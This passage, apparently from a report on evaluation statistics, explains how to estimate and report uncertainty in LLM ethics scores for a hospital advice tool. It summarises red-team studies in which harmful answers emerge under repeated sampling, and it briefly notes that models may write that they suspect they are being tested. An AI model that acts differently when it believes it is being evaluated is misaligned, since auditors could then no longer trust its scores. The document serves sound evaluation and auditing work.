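For a fixed set of scenarios, repeats also give evidence of how precise the score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five outcomes always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they agree. With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues therefore ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs disagree on few of those 220 tasks, a narrow interval for the whole set is justified.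 On recorded results, the method gave narrower intervals than a random selection of 1,100 runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 31%. The intervals cover only the planned runs on those tasks, so they don't apply to new tasks.

Measuring how much a model's answers vary on each scenario requires repeated calls, since a single answer gives no information about that variation. Estimating an action likelihood near 0.5 to within ±0.10 takes about 96 answers.

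Recent studies use very different numbers of repeats, partly because they measure different things. *Introducing HALC* (2025) tested 2 to 50 repeats for prompts that label texts and concluded that a few were enough to measure a prompt's overall performance. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), which compares ethical decisions across logically equivalent phrasings, draws 30 answers for each model, scenario and phrasing, on the grounds that this is enough to detect an effect of 0.30 with 80% probability. If the effect is a difference between action likelihoods of 0.35 and 0.65, the usual sample-size calculation gives about 40. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes.

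### Rare severe answers

Suppose one answer in 1,000 advises the nurse to falsify the patient's record. This lowers the mean score by at most 0.001, far less than any standard error in the 2,400-call example. But if p is the probability of a bad answer, the chance of at least one in k independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, the chance is 63% over 1,000 uses and 95% over 3,000.

An evaluator who sees no bad answers in N independent draws can put an upper limit on p, the probability of a bad answer. The probability of N clean answers is (1 − p)^N, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/N, an approximation known as the rule of three.

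| Rate of bad answers | Clean draws needed to rule it out | Chance of at least one in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10% |

The evaluator needs about 300 draws of the nurse's case to rule out a rate of 1% for it, and draws from other scenarios don't count. If all 2,400 answers in a test of 200 scenarios are clean, the average rate over those scenarios is probably below 0.13%. But each scenario has only 12 answers, so the upper bound on any one scenario's rate is 22%.

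Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change an evaluator's beliefs about the harm rate. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that current tests are large enough for common harms and far too small for very rare ones. The calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. If a judge recognizes only half of the harmful answers, 300 clean grades rule out only harm rates above 2%, instead of those above 1%.

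Small samples can make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 answers per prompt and found that estimated failure rates started near zero and stabilized only after a moderate number of draws. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five relatively small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

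A model judge identified the harmful answers, and its mistakes may explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and each request is sampled 10,000 times, it will flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even when every answer is harmless. Evaluators searching for rare events should therefore have people check the answers the judge flags.

### Adaptive sampling

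Repeating every scenario the same number of times wastes calls on scenarios where the model never varies. Suppose a model always gives the same verdict in 160 of 200 scenarios and splits evenly between two verdicts in the other 40. With ten repeats of each scenario, the standard error for this fixed set of scenarios is 0.005. If the evaluator could use all 2,000 calls on the 40 scenarios where the verdict varies, the standard error would be 0.0022. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which scenarios these are, so adaptive sampling starts by collecting a few answers to every scenario, then collects more where those answers differ.

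Stopping early when the first answers agree biases the estimate. Suppose the evaluator stops after five identical answers and otherwise draws 20 more. A model with an action likelihood of 0.90 gives five identical answers 59% of the time, and the evaluator records 1.00. The average estimate is 0.95, so the model looks more decisive than it is. To avoid this, the evaluator can use the first five answers only to decide how many more to draw, and compute the estimate from the new answers alone. This requires some new draws even when the first five answers are identical.

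*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an adaptive tool published by the UK AI Security Institute. It stops sampling a question, or a whole group of questions, once the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width or has nearly stopped shrinking. In nine trials with 200 questions and ten planned answers to each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the calls, and no score would have changed by more than 0.022. In the three trials with the largest savings, however, it would have stopped after 54 to 142 answers, too few to cover all 200 questions. An ethics test that stopped so early could miss the only scenario in which the model fails severely.

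Optstop has a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, and so samples for longer. The safeguard applies only to rates near zero, so an evaluator should score a bad answer as 1 and a safe answer as 0. With the opposite scoring, a model that answers safely 99.9% of the time would not trigger the safeguard.

### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

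An evaluator who watches the results and decides when to stop can make a chance result look reliable. Suppose a test requires 299 clean answers to rule out a 1% rate of bad answers, and one of the 299 is bad. The evaluator extends the test to 473 answers, because a test planned at that length could have allowed one bad answer. Each plan alone would wrongly pass a model with a 1% rate about 5% of the time. The option to extend raises that risk to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

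The same problem affects ordinary confidence intervals. If an evaluator checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the 95% interval excludes an even split, a model that is evenly split will appear to have a preference about 19% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) criticizes existing methods for efficient testing because their intervals may fail under repeated monitoring.

Pilditch replies that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the prior and the data, so they remain valid whatever the reason for stopping. However, the intervals can still contain the true value less often than their stated probability. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the limited sample size.

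*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for testing software-engineering systems, has the evaluator set a minimum number of runs, a target interval width and a token budget. Choosing these before the test prevents the evaluator from stopping when the results happen to suit them. The minimum is needed because the textbook interval has zero width after a few identical answers, and so would meet any target. A fixed rule can still produce intervals that are too narrow, but the evaluator can measure this error beforehand by applying the rule to simulated models with known action likelihoods.

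Other methods let the evaluator stop at any time. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which the evaluator names a verdict in advance, such as "report the error", and samples until there is enough evidence that it is the model's most frequent verdict. The probability of wrongly certifying the verdict stays below a chosen limit whenever sampling stops. This flexibility usually requires more calls than a test of fixed size. Choosing adaptively which questions to sample may not save enough calls to make up the difference, since *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which sampling all questions uniformly may be competitive.

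## What to report to an auditor

An auditor has to decide whether a score supports a claim about a system. Suppose a hospital accepts an advice tool only if it scores at least 0.78 on a test of moral scenarios, and the developer reports a mean of 0.80. In the table, the first two limits come from 200 scenarios in a single wording, with ten repeats each. The last comes from 200 scenarios in six wordings, with two repeats.

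| What the score should describe | Lower 95% limit | Reaches 0.78? |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tested scenarios | 0.784 | Yes |
| Scenarios of their kind | 0.772 | No |
| Scenarios of their kind, in other wordings too | 0.763 | No |

The mean is 0.80 in every row, but the tool passes only if the score is meant to describe the tested scenarios alone. A claim that the tool gives nurses sound ethical advice covers untested cases described in nurses' own words, so it has to rest on the lowest of the three limits. The hospital and the developer should agree on the estimand before the test, because afterwards each can pick the row that suits it.

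They also have to agree on a confidence level. Since the hospital only worries about scores that are too low, it could use a one-sided 95% limit, which lies 1.645 standard errors below the mean. The three limits then become 0.787, 0.777 and 0.769, and the verdicts stay the same. At a one-sided 90% level, the limit for scenarios of their kind would rise to 0.782, and the tool would pass.

The pass mark may also be uncertain. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises that baselines such as human performance should be statistically robust. If the pass mark of 0.78 is the previous tool's score on the same scenarios, the auditor needs a paired comparison of the hospital's two tools. In the earlier example of two paired models, the difference had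 a standard error of 0.016, so a lead of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

### Who bears the doubt

An interval from 0.772 to 0.828 doesn't show that the tool meets the mark, and it doesn't show that the tool misses it either. Under a strict rule, the tool passes only if the lower limit reaches 0.78, so the developer bears the doubt. Under a lenient rule, the tool fails only if the upper limit lies below 0.78, so the nurses and their patients bear it. With a standard error of 0.014, the two rules have these consequences:

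| True score | Chance of passing, strict rule | Chance of passing, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | almost 0% | 19% |
| 0.76 | almost 0% | 71% |
| 0.78 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.80 | 29% | almost 100% |
| 0.82 | 81% | almost 100% |

The lenient rule also rewards developers for testing badly. With only 20 scenarios and one answer to each, the standard error is about 0.09, and any score above 0.60 would pass. Under the strict rule, a developer with a good system gains from a larger test. Safety engineers already use strict rules like this. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from Princeton University researchers to NIST's draft guidance on testing, points out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service.

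However, the strict rule is expensive to meet. A tool with a true score of 0.80 should pass, but to give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 785 scenarios with ten repeats each. If the result also has to hold for other wordings, and wordings vary as much as in the 2,400-call example, the developer would need at least 18 wordings, however many scenarios the test contained. A small company may not be able to afford that, especially if people have to check every scenario.

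Whoever makes a claim should normally have to support it. A developer who says that a tool meets the mark should show a lower limit above the mark, and a regulator who accuses the developer of selling a tool that falls below the mark should show an upper limit below it. The range between the two, here 0.752 to 0.808, is undecided, and within it the auditor can ask for more data under a stopping rule fixed in advance. The right amount of caution also depends on how the hospital uses the tool. The Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be adequate for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone.

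### A model report

The table shows a completed report for an invented tool. The tool answers in free text, and a model judge decides whether its advice matches the hospital's answer key.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and rule | Advice matches the key in at least 78% of answers; the lower 95% limit must reach 0.78; both fixed on September 1, 2026 |
| Estimand | Mean probability of a match, over scenarios of this kind and over paraphrases that nurses might use |
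| Design | 200 unrelated scenarios × 6 wordings × 2 repeats = 2,400 answers |
| System | Model version "advice-2026-08-20", provider, full system prompt, temperature 1, top-p 0.99, medium reasoning effort; calls made September 14–16, 2026 |
| Refusals | 24 answers, counted as not matching; the score without them is 0.81 |
| Variance components | Scenario 0.0267; wording 0.0009; scenario-by-wording 0.0200; repeat 0.1124 |
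| Judge | Version, settings and rubric; people regraded one random answer per scenario, and of these 200 the judge had wrongly passed 3 and wrongly failed 3 |
| Score | 0.80; 95% interval 0.763 to 0.837, or 0.756 to 0.844 with judge error |
| Severe answers | None in the main test; 300 extra draws for each of three high-risk scenarios gave 0, 0 and 1, so the upper 95% limits are 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.6% |
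| Other runs | One pilot of 480 calls on 40 other scenarios; no other full run |
| Raw outputs | Every prompt, answer, judge's grade and human grade, with the time of each call |

The tool fails the strict rule, since 0.756 is below 0.78. When each variance component is divided by the corresponding number in the design, wording and judge error each account for 30% of the variance of the final score, the choice of scenarios for 27%, and random variation among repeats for only 9%. Judge error contributes this much, even though the judge agreed with people on 97% of the sample, because 200 regraded answers give only a rough estimate of the judge's average error. To narrow the interval, the developer should therefore add wordings and human grades before adding repeats.

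The entry for severe answers needs its own criterion, because the hospital might reject the tool over one such answer, whatever its average. The International Network likewise recommends choosing a statistic that fits the purpose, such as a mean for typical performance and a worst-case figure for risk.

To re-run the test, an auditor needs the exact scenarios, wordings and system prompt, the model version and its settings, the judge with its rubric, and the rule for refusals. The International Network warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so it asks evaluators to record the provider. It also asks them to record an identifier for the exact version of the test code. If the service doesn't let evaluators set a temperature, they should report that instead of a number.

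The re-run won't reproduce 0.80 exactly. With the same scenarios and wordings, the two scores should be within 1.9 points of each other 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests the model, the provider's settings or the test code has changed. If the auditor writes 200 new scenarios of the same kind, the two scores should usually be within 3.9 points of each other.

Raw outputs let the auditor recalculate the score without calling the model. The auditor can count refusals differently, check the standard error or have other people grade the answers. Once a company retires the model, these outputs are the only remaining evidence. They can also contain faults that aren't reflected in the score. The Princeton researchers had a language model check full transcripts from a customer-service test against fixed rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which were not visible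 in the final accuracy scores. In the nurse's case, an answer might recommend a report, which matches the key, but also suggest backdating it.

Publishing the scenarios would let anyone re-run the test, but later models might then be trained on them. The developer can avoid this by giving the full set to the auditor in confidence and publishing only a few examples.

### How a report can mislead

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. The simplest case is a developer who runs the test several times and publishes only the best result. Suppose a model's answers match the key 80% of the time on average, and each run poses each of the 200 scenarios once. The best of ten runs will typically score about 84%. A standard error computed from that run alone won't show that the developer selected it. The auditor needs a list of all the runs, so the model report has an entry for them.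 The International Network advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. It also treats preregistration (fixing the research plan before collecting data) as best practice.

A developer can gain more by choosing how to combine repeats. The next table uses five answers per scenario and the Beta(4,1) model from the earlier example, which has a mean score of 0.80.

| A scenario counts as passed if | Score |
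|---|---|
| all five answers match the key | 0.44 |
| at least three of the five match | 0.88 |
| at least one of the five matches | 0.99 |

All three figures describe the same model. The last method, pass@k, makes sense for programming, where a user can test five programs and keep the one that works. A nurse who receives five pieces of conflicting advice cannot test them this way, so a pass@5 score of 0.99 would be almost useless as a measure of the advice's quality.

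Unlabelled error bars cause a similar problem. If a report gives "0.80 ± 0.014" and 0.014 is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from 0.772 to 0.828, and the tool fails the strict rule. If 0.014 is already the half-width of a 95% interval, the lower limit is 0.786 and the tool passes. The 0.014 could also be the standard deviation between runs. A label such as "95% confidence interval" is incomplete unless the report also states which sources of uncertainty the interval covers (repeats, scenarios, wordings, judge error).

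Dividing a test into many subscales produces differences by chance. Suppose the 200 scenarios cover ten moral topics with 20 scenarios each, and the tool's true score is 0.80 on every topic. With ten repeats, its best topic will typically score about 0.87 and its worst about 0.73, and a report could present this as a strength in honesty and a weakness in loyalty. If the developer compares the tool with an equally good rival on each topic, at the usual 5% significance level, at least one difference will look significant 40% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Subscales can also cause a good system to fail. If the hospital required an observed score of 0.78 on every topic, this tool would pass only about 2% of the time.

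A developer may also adjust the system prompt until the tool does well on the test scenarios. Re-running the same test won't reveal this, because the tuned prompt works on those scenarios, whereas a lucky run would fall back towards the average. New scenarios will reveal it if the score drops by much more than the 3.9 points that chance could explain.

The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentages. With 200 scenarios, this split would leave 40 to 60 for the reported score and increase the margin of error from 2.8 points to between five and six. For an audit, it makes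 more sense for developers to tune on their own scenarios and for the auditor to keep the 200 private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI kept models from seeing its chemistry test for the US government for the same reason.

### What official guidance asks for

On January 30, 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, the draft that the Princeton researchers commented on. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until March 31. NIST AI 800-2 was still a draft in July, when the International Network cited it as an "Initial Public Draft".

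NIST's draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not claiming more than a test covers, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. In passages that the Princeton researchers quote or paraphrase, NIST names two sources of error that add up, the random sampling of answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It also warns that the analysis may leave out prompt format, which can shift results at random or systematically. For the hospital, an evaluator following this advice would report the limit of 0.772 and note in the text that other wordings might lower it. NIST also suggests considering results for individual items alongside the average, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

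In their comment, the Princeton researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Their evidence comes from over 500 test runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each task run five times. The models' accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their reliability improved only marginally. The researchers also want evaluators to vary the prompts, report the worst outcomes and show how much results vary on each task, which separates consistent failures from random ones.

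NIST's approach is reasonable for an average score, since repeats are rarely the best use of a limited budget. The Princeton proposal is better for a claim about consistency, which requires more than one answer per scenario. But five runs are too few to learn much about any single scenario, so the requirement would mainly help auditors see how common inconsistency is across a whole test. The evidence also concerns software agents that carry out tasks, and the researchers call it preliminary.

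The International Network's guidance covers most of what to report about the model. The Network asks for several trials per item, a standard error or an interval, complete logs from the tested model and the judge, and a check of the judge against human grades on a representative sample. The evaluator should also report when a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. This could matter for moral tests, because a dilemma that must be answered with one letter doesn't look much like a real request for advice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the Network's first of this kind.

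However, its scope excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what an action likelihood measures. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it offers no rule for pass marks. The NIST draft has a similar limit. According to Smith, it describes automated benchmarks as less effective for subjective evaluations. Neither document was written for ethics scores, but an evaluator can use the statistical advice in both.

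NIST has since turned to other subjects. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organizations a general four-stage method for designing their own assessments. In November, NIST opened comments on a draft about uplift, the extra help a model gives its user (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold outside the test, which for the hospital's tool would involve wordings like those nurses use. Reproducibility would require the model report to include the settings and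 prompts. These general standards don't specify a number of repeats or a particular kind of interval.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

The Illinois law, the California bill and the White House accord deal mainly with catastrophic risks, company procedures and the conduct of auditors. None of them appears to require a moral score or a statement of its uncertainty.

Illinois went furthest in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers, those that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Annual audits start in 2028. The Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), requires an audit "of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' plans for managing risk. According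 to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), these plans must address the assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the developer's own use of its models. The auditor would probably review an ethics score only if the developer had included a moral test in its plan.

Some of the Act's provisions would still help with such a test. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Those materials could include raw outputs. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST, so drafts like AI 800-2 may influence what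 auditors come to expect.

California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct, but it would not prescribe what auditors measure. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for companies that break it.

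A hospital that wants an ethics score reported with its uncertainty therefore has to ask for it. It can require the items in the model report as a condition of purchase and specify the estimand, the pass mark and the rule for doubtful results in the contract.
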